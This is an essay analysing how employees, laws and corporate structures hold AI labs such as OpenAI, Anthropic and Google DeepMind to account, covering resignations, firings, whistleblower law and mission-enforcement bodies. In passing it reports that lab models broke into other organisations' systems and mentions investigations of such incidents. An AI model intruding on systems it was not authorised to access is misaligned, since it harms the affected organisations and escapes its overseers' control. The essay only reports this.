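Leaving a company normally frees people to criticise it, but under these agreements they could lose their vested shares if they did. The people who had stayed longest, and probably knew most, had the most to lose. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises not to disparage it.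 Anthropic had also made some departing staff promise not to disparage it, and that summer it told them that they were free to disclose those promises and to raise safety concerns.

In June, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half of them signed anonymously. They argued that labs know far more about their systems' risks than they have to disclose, and that without effective government oversight employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024). In Bovens's terms, these employees were offering a forum the means to check the labs' accounts, which it needs in order to judge them.

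The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support open criticism, and not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. An employee who misjudged this could give trade secrets to a rival.

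### The letter from more than 1,300 employees

By July 2026, internal critics had much more support from colleagues. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that more than 1,300 people at the leading labs, including some senior researchers, signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter is apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

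Dismissing 394 critics would disrupt a company much more than dismissing one. The request was also easier to grant than most. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, which wouldn't commit anyone to doing so, and if every lab slowed down at once, none would fall behind the others.

Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. But their models had also just broken into other organisations' systems, which alone could explain the pauses. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

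### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

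According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as a way of raising Anthropic's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but argued that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to cut corners. An outsider who had read Anthropic's own essays could have made much the same argument.

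The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), far more than earlier resignations had. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that the launch was well prepared, with a Wall Street Journal article appearing 18 minutes before the first post. But paddo attributes the reach mainly to the reaction of people who still worked at the labs.

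Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of that above 10% within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Five days after the posts, Dario Amodei said on CNN that he and Coxon agreed far more than they disagreed.

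### Whether agreeing with a critic is self-criticism

Self-criticism requires acting on a problem as well as discussing it. Anthropic's staff certainly discussed this one. The person in charge of its alignment research said publicly that the company has no adequate plan, which is unusual, and a current employee would not have said so in an organisation that punished disagreement.

But Coxon had made two claims, that AI could kill everyone and that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Anthropic can easily accept the first, because its mission already assumes that AI is dangerous. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because it didn't extend to the remedy. The day before the CNN interview, Amodei had published an essay on pacing that ruled out halting model training or technical progress.

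That is too harsh, because that autumn Anthropic paused some training, let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next model and promised a waiting period before using new frontier models in its own research.

Coxon probably deserves little of the credit. The pause came before he resigned. Anthropic announced the access for evaluators four days after his posts, on the same day that Altman made a similar promise, and rival companies rarely arrange such access in four days. The delay and the waiting period came later, so his posts may have contributed to them, but the incidents with Claude may have too.

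A company can also listen carefully to a critic and keep its plan. If Anthropic has considered a temporary ban and thinks the ban would let a less careful developer take the lead, it disagrees with Coxon for reasons that people can examine. But any agreement with a critic would be empty if nothing could change the plan. Anthropic could show that its plan can change by stating in advance which test result, or which offer from a rival, would make it stop. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a very demanding condition for a company whose head of alignment science already says it has no clear plan.

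### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's audit of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

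OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish the details.

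The three gave different explanations. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning possible to monitor, and described checking with managers and removing sensitive details before sharing anything.

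Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that company policies on the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". They denied leaking a story about the company's models to the press. They addressed the letter to three OpenAI bodies that oversee safety or the company's mission, and asked the company to keep its promise to outside auditors and state clearly how staff may work with them.

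Both accounts could be partly true. Staff may have broken a rule about confidential material while doing what they thought their job required, and a company may enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. To settle this, someone independent would have to compare the written rules at the time with the messages the researchers sent, and check whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar conduct. The bodies that received the letter would be well placed to ask for this.

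Even if OpenAI was right about all three, it hasn't explained the details, and a researcher who doesn't know which message to METR broke the rule will probably send fewer messages. The company has good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public, but it could publish the rule without discussing them.

Compared with the other cases, the dismissals suggest that labs tolerate opinions more readily than disclosures. Hubinger could say that AI might kill everyone, and hundreds of OpenAI employees could ask for ways to slow down. The disputes over the exit agreements and the dismissals concerned what people could reveal about the company. Four cases can't establish a pattern, and every company guards its secrets. But outsiders who want to hold a lab to account need this information more than another opinion about the danger.

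### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, endorsed the 2024 Right to Warn letter, whose signatories wanted to make it safer to criticise AI companies from inside. But on October 8, 2026, he published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

There is a good case for taking this advice. Talented people speed up a lab's work, whatever they think of its strategy. Their presence also reassures the public, since a company with a famous safety team looks careful even if it overrules the team. Leaving can also improve a person's judgement. Zarkesh, the former Anthropic researcher, recognised the full extent of their motivated reasoning only after leaving, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that he wished he had left OpenAI sooner.

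Critics who stay often think that things would be worse if they left. Hirschman discussed officials in President Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and carried on. The doubters could feel that they had done their duty, and everyone else could feel that the government had heard both sides. A safety researcher who objects before every launch and never stops one may be in the same position.

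However, a lab that loses its most careful people will keep building AI and replace them, perhaps with people who worry less. The earlier example of 30 staff shows how quickly a team's chance of catching a problem could fall. Outside evaluators also need help from insiders. METR could read about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI because people there prepared and explained them.

Critics who leave and critics who stay can also support each other. Hirschman came to accept this when he wrote about the events of 1989 in East Germany, where thousands fled to the West and their leaving encouraged those who remained to protest. Coxon's resignation attracted attention, and Hubinger's reply gave it credibility because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. If Hubinger had left the year before, the company could have described both as former employees whose knowledge was out of date.

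Bengio's advice therefore seems more persuasive for some jobs than for others. A lab that loses a pretraining researcher like Coxon loses some speed and hardly any oversight, but losing the person who checks models for dangerous behaviour may reduce oversight more than speed. People who stay for the sake of their influence should be able to name a decision they changed. If they can't after two years, the lab is probably benefiting from their reputation while they have little influence on its decisions.

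### What the law protects

The Right to Warn signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly addresses this problem. It forbids frontier developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger doesn't come from illegal conduct.

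Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher who discovers a problem may not qualify. A general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation. Under SB 53, catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. To be protected, employees must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or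 a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist, posts on X or sends material to METR.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to committee. The bill would protect employees and contractors in any role across the AI industry who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law had been broken. Companies couldn't make them sign away this protection. Until Congress passes the bill, federal protection depends on older laws written for other purposes, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could help an engineer at a listed lab who thinks the company is misleading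 investors about safety.

The European Union extended its whistleblower directive to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026, and its AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if official channels have failed, the danger is imminent, or reporting to the authorities would be useless or risky. But it applies only to breaches of EU law, and member states enforce it through their own courts, so it offers little to a researcher fired by a lab in San Francisco.

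Coxon's warning falls outside nearly all of these rules. He wasn't in a safety role, he addressed the public, and he accused his employer of following a reckless strategy, which isn't a crime. The law also does little for an employee who thinks a lab is slowly lowering its standards, when no single step creates a specific danger. Korbak worked on safety, but if he was dismissed for what he told METR, SB 53 wouldn't clearly help him, because an outside evaluator isn't on its list of people an employee may tell. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to that list, with rules to protect trade secrets, so that staff would be protected when they speak to outsiders their labs have invited in.

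## How staff and outsiders use the stated mission against the organisation

Critics can quote a company's own promises back at it even without better whistleblower laws. A company that says it works for the good of humanity can't easily dismiss criticism on that subject as irrelevant to its work.

The best argument that moral framing improves accountability is that staff and outsiders can use the stated mission against the organisation. If a company has promised not to build weapons, critics only have to show that it is building one, which is a question of fact, whereas critics of an arms manufacturer have to persuade it to care about something new.

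A public promise also makes critics harder to dismiss as disloyal, because they are defending what the company says it stands for. It helps staff act together too, since thousands of people with different politics have all read it. In Bovens's terms, the promise provides a standard for judging the company, but not a forum to do the judging or any consequences.

### Whether talk leads to action or replaces it

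Aspirational talk is what an organisation says about itself that its practice doesn't yet match. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argued that such a gap isn't necessarily bad, because it can lead companies to behave more responsibly. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.)

Suppose a bank announces that it treats men and women equally while it still pays women less. The announcement attracts recruits who expect equal pay, gives journalists a reason to ask for the figures, and embarrasses the managers who approved it. After a few years, the bank may find it easier to raise women's pay than to keep explaining the gap. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) cites a study that called this process "creeping commitment". The study looked at banks that had adopted voluntary standards for responsible lending.

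The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson saw talk have the opposite effect. His *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) describes a city whose leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 building projects before an election and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election, they moved it to second from the bottom. The next budget left the school out, and the city carried out only one of the projects in that budget the following year, a new town hall. The politicians kept the support of people who wanted a school by making speeches, and of others by including their projects in the budget, while spending money on only one building.

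Brunsson later argued more generally that talk in one direction makes up for action in the opposite direction. For example, a company that sets up a council on gender equality reassures people that somebody is dealing with the problem, which lets the company put off dealing with it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, reply that this sometimes happens, but that it is too short-sighted to treat it as a general rule, because talk can take years to change what people do. They concede that the delay can also be indefinite. Several chocolate makers have said they support ending child slavery, yet child labour still keeps West African cocoa cheap.

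Both theories predict a gap between words and conduct today, so the existence of a gap doesn't favour either. To test which theory fits better, researchers would have to follow promises until they fall due and compare the companies that made them with similar companies that promised nothing.

In *Limited accountability and awareness*, Lu (2025) checked whether 1,041 firms met their targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) failed and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared. The remaining 61% apparently met theirs, but firms choose their own targets and may pick ones they would have reached anyway.

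The media covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their emissions targets, and the firms that failed suffered no significant loss in share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings. If bad publicity is the only penalty and reaches 3 firms in 88, a firm gains by missing its target unless the publicity would cost it more than about 29 times what it saves. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, journalists were more likely to report an outcome that the firm had disclosed than to investigate independently.

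The evidence that public statements improve a company's practices comes mostly from interviews and case studies. Lisa Koep interviewed people who work on corporate responsibility, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing. People whose job is to write such statements have a reason to think they work. Christensen and colleagues cite research on how talk about sustainability changed Shell's practices. But BP, which once rebranded itself as "Beyond Petroleum", announced in 2025 that it would spend more on oil and gas and less on renewable energy.

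Christensen and colleagues say that aspirations need pressure from critics to work. This is sensible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because they can explain any failure as a lack of pressure. The emissions study at least suggests that pressure is usually weak. AI labs get far more attention than most firms in that study, so their promises ought to be harder to abandon quietly.

### Google and Project Maven

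In 2018, Google's staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They cited the company's motto, "Don't be evil", and said that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon was no excuse. About a dozen employees resigned.

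That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles for its use of AI, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

"Don't be evil" doesn't obviously forbid Maven, since someone could sincerely believe that better image recognition would help the military avoid killing civilians. The protesters' letter had asked for a written rule that mentioned weapons, and their main achievement was to get one, which staff could quote much more precisely next time.

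Google gave up little to satisfy the protesters. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, a tiny sum for a company with annual revenue of more than $100 billion, although some managers had hoped it would lead to much larger contracts. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the military's.

### "Don't be evil" as a contract

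In 2019, Google fired three employees who had protested against a trial of its software by US Customs and Border Protection, which was separating families seeking asylum. Google said they had broken its data-security rules. Two years later they sued, arguing that Google had fired them for obeying its code of conduct (ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don't be evil' code*).

The last line of Google's code of conduct told staff not to be evil and added, "if you see something that you think isn't right -- speak up!" Google expected employees to sign the code as a condition of employment, according to the Motherboard report quoted in Slashdot's *Fired Employees Sue Google For Breaching 'Don't Be Evil' Part of Contract*. The three fired employees said they had spoken up about something they thought was wrong, and that Google had therefore broken the contract by dismissing them.

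The second half of the sentence, about speaking up, was more useful than the first. Whether three people lost their jobs for speaking up is a much more ordinary question for a court than whether it is evil to supply a border agency, which a judge would have had trouble deciding.

No court answered either question. Dave and Love reported for Reuters that the workers settled a related labour case with Google in March 2022 on undisclosed terms, and that the contract lawsuit was dismissed too. Their lawyer said they were emotionally exhausted and had weighed this against the chance to reveal more evidence about Project Vivian, Google's effort to quell worker activism. The settlement was probably good for the three of them, but it left other employees unsure whether the code protects them.

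### How Google dropped its weapons pledge

In February 2025, Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles but kept broader commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, and his co-author argued in the announcement that democracies should lead in developing AI.

Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, wrote in Transformer that Hassabis had nevertheless told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed. Hassabis may have meant that Google's underlying values had not changed. But Christensen and colleagues would probably call this re-narration, in which an organisation selectively retells its past to suit what it is doing now.

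In April 2026, Google announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified military work. It allows Google's models to be used for any lawful government purpose. It also says they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on BBC interviews. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind that October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto particular uses. Google replied that it reviews such contracts consistently, including against its AI principles.

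Turner had tried to stop the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes sending Hassabis proposed restrictions that experts in military law had praised. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who had not acted on it by the time Google signed. Senior managers had insisted that the company wouldn't sign.

Turner could still cite one specific promise. In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a shorter version of the essay published under Turner's pen name, turntrout, says that the signatories could honestly explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. Google could argue that the contract's clause on human oversight keeps it within the pledge. Turner and Kirsch would answer that the clause is too weak to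 stop anything. Because the work is classified, outsiders can't check who is right.

A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October in protest at a Pentagon contract (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

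Liguori had been in a team that looked for ways to use AI for good, and had worked on using it to make electricity grids more efficient. She came to think of this as "building the nice face of the devil", according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She felt hypocritical talking about good causes without mentioning Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing deal that Google and Amazon signed with Israel. Google says its work there isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Her complaint is close to Brunsson's theory, in which one department can satisfy people who want good works while another serves a different customer, without anyone in either having to be insincere.

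The protests hurt Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that a new Gemini model was months late, and that some company sources partly blamed low morale. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a bitter internal fight over defence contracts. Google kept the Pentagon contract, but Breese reports that it reversed its policy of gagging former staff, a smaller change that Liguori helped to win.

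Since 2018, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had signed similar contracts, so a protester who left over military work had fewer places to go. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms, which showed other companies what could happen if they refused. Google had already removed the rule that the Maven protesters won, and it had become tougher with protesters, firing about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus.

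### OpenAI's board and staff in November 2023

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board was supposed to put humanity ahead of investors. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their announcement said that OpenAI's structure existed to advance its mission and that the board remained committed to that mission.

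Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They also appealed to the mission, accusing the directors of not caring enough about it and of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

The directors had a point, because the mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, which doesn't require OpenAI to survive. If a leader whom the board couldn't trust was likely to build AGI dangerously, closing the company might have served the mission well. The staff also had a point, because if they all moved to Microsoft, they would build much the same technology without a nonprofit board above them.

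The two sides therefore disagreed about what Altman and Microsoft would do. Nobody at OpenAI could object to the mission, but it was too vague to settle that disagreement or help them choose between two plans. Vague goals let people with different aims work together because each believes the goal means what they want it to mean. Christensen and colleagues note that this helps managers agree on an aspiration but makes it harder for them to carry it out.

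Bargaining power settled the dispute. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. One of the three, Ilya Sutskever, had signed the employees' letter. Staff also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, so it is unclear from their letter how much they were defending the mission and how much the sale.

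The board's complaint about Altman's candour was much more specific than the mission, and employees could have judged it if they had known the facts, but the directors gave no examples at the time. Six months later, one of them, Helen Toner, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. Toner's examples might not have changed many minds, but staff could have discussed them as well as which side cared more about humanity.

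### The former employees' brief

The next dispute was about a more specific promise. OpenAI planned a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the company. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

Former OpenAI employees wrote that taking away the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025)). They also argued that breaking OpenAI's commitments would betray the trust of staff and donors who had joined and supported it because of them, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). This goes further than an accusation of hypocrisy, because a lab that hires people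 more easily by making a promise has already received something in return for it.

The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief. In the order, quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, the judge wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court. The former employees knew most about what OpenAI had told them, which was not useful to the court at that stage.

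Another appeal went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could act on it. On April 23, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, sent a letter asking them to intervene (Goldman, 2025). Twelve days later, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that it had decided this after talking to both attorneys general and to civic leaders. Those talks were already under way when the letter appeared, so the letter may have made little difference.

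### When a stated mission gives critics power

The table compares the five disputes.

| Dispute | What critics cited | Who could apply pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | "Don't be evil" | About 4,000 staff | Google let the contract end and ruled out weapons |
| Google lawsuit, 2021 | A duty to speak up | A court | Settlement without a ruling |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Benefit to all humanity | More than 700 staff | Altman returned |
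| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Nonprofit control | Two attorneys general | OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | A pledge on autonomous weapons | Staff who resigned | Google kept the contract |

In these five famous disputes, critics got what they wanted when a large share of hard-to-replace staff acted together or when officials had legal power over the decision. The pledge on autonomous weapons was the most precise of the five promises and still failed, so specific wording wasn't enough by itself. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in other ways, especially in how much the company had to give up.

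Staff power can also weaken accountability. The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI forced out most of the directors whose job was to hold the company to its mission. The employees may have been right, but a board that its staff can remove in five days will find it hard to enforce an unpopular decision.

Specific wording also lets critics show that a company has broken its word. This works better when the company can't simply delete the wording. Google could remove its ban on weapons with a blog post, but OpenAI had to deal with two attorneys general before it could change who controlled it.

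Publicity matters because somebody has to notice the breach, and it matters more when a particular body has to respond. Hassabis could pass Turner's proposal to colleagues and hear no more about it. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 addressed their letter to its oversight bodies, which are at least responsible for the subject.

If critics use every precise promise against the company that made it, its lawyers will advise it to make only vague ones, such as a promise to benefit humanity. Critics can reduce this problem by accepting that a company may change a promise for good reasons, provided that it announces and explains the change before making a decision that the old promise would have ruled out. Google removed its weapons list 14 months before it announced the Pentagon contract, which gave staff time to object. However, Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed made it harder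 for them to know what they were objecting to.

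## Who can enforce a mission

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company after talks with two officials who had legal power over it. Most people who hear a lab describe its mission have no such power. In Bovens's terms, a lab is accountable for its mission only if a particular body can question it about a reasonably definite duty and the lab can face consequences for a bad answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built legal structures meant to provide this accountability, and events in 2026 tested some of them.

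### What a public benefit corporation owes

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Shareholders could sue the directors of an ordinary company for giving up profit to benefit the public. The law gives directors of a public benefit corporation useful freedom to make that choice, but does much less to pressure them into making it.

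Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Together, they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A member of the public can't bring this kind of suit, because the directors owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit. (Someone whom an AI product has injured can still sue on ordinary grounds, such as negligence.)

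The threshold is far higher for an unlisted company. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so 2% of its shares would have cost about $17 billion. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on November 20. At that price, about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million, are enough to sue, so 225 people with 100 shares each could do so together.

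The plaintiffs would probably lose. A well-informed director with no conflict of interest meets the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Suppose Anthropic's directors read the safety tests for a new model, listened to people who wanted more time, and released it a month early for the revenue. Even if many sensible people objected, the plaintiffs would have to show that no sensible person could agree with the decision. The same test would protect the directors if they delayed the model and lost the revenue.

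The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit, but it needn't publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The board sets the objectives and chooses how to measure progress, so it could report success every time by choosing easy objectives.

### OpenAI's promises to two states

Under Delaware law, OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the state's attorney general. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

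In October 2025, after a year of review, both officials agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for several commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the commercial company and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, without the usual balancing against profit. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the commercial company but may attend all its board meetings.

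The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission every year, make senior managers available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes. These include a sale of control, a new mission for the commercial company and any loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

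Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the boards of the company and the charity had the same members with one exception, and that OpenAI had a year to add just one more director who did not sit on both. The same directors may therefore approve a launch for the company and then have to judge it for the charity. OpenAI must train them every year to keep the two jobs separate, but even conscientious directors would find that hard.

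Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares, so if it opposed a removal and every share had one vote, about nine tenths of the other shares would have to be voted in favour. The nonprofit will receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to want the company to move quickly.

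Other gaps concern what the attorneys general can examine. OpenAI hasn't published the document that sets out the safety committee's full powers. California can hire experts at OpenAI's expense only to review changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a sale, and not to study a dangerous model. Critics told CalMatters (2025), in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, that the agreement had many gaps. Still, it allows the two attorneys general to enforce a definite list of duties in court, which is not true of most corporate missions.

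### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on a private body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, instead of public officials to enforce its mission. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which these shares let the trustees choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions.

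The trustees can now elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing. This is a serious power because a board can replace a chief executive. Anthropic doesn't expect the trustees to use it over everyday business. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they should concentrate on extreme, long-range risks, for example by making sure its leaders have reason to test models for catastrophic dangers and not just to be first to market.

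But the trustees have no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Anthropic's seven founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of those votes, including votes for the directors whom the trustees don't choose. Employees have another class of shares, with votes on a few matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff had no such right in November 2023, but they overruled the board by threatening to leave.

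If that reading is correct, the Trust can restrain the founders only while many employees support it or stay neutral. It would work best when the founders' own staff thought their plan reckless, and worst when staff shared the founders' mistaken belief. People who joined for the same mission are more likely than most to share one. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, so they may need outside evaluators to tell them when to worry.

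### What a stock market listing changes

A listing usually gives outside investors more say over a company, but at Anthropic they get very little, because the founders hold most of the general votes and the trustees choose most of the directors. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put founder control first in the headline of their article on the filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Founder control makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which Nasdaq excuses from some of its rules on independent directors. Outside investors couldn't vote the directors out, whether they wanted Anthropic to take more precautions or fewer.

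Shareholders can still sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to value the shares below those of an ordinary company. A lower price would hurt employees who own shares, and they can now see the price every day. The founders could therefore lose staff over a costly pause, even though they can't be outvoted on it.

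Spending commitments may have more influence than shareholders. Hoffman and colleagues report that Anthropic had agreed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. It needs revenue to pay for them, and a long pause would interrupt that revenue. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. For example, Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers financing for it, bought about $1 billion of shares when Anthropic listed. But the listing raised about $117 billion, which would help Anthropic survive a pause.

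Listing also brings new duties to disclose information. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic now has to describe its risks accurately. But they would be suing over their own losses rather than harm to the public. Mowshowitz complains that the filing barely mentions the risk of human extinction and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic tells recruits that it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but it has an obvious reason to sound more ordinary when it is selling shares.

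### Musk's lawsuit and the missing word

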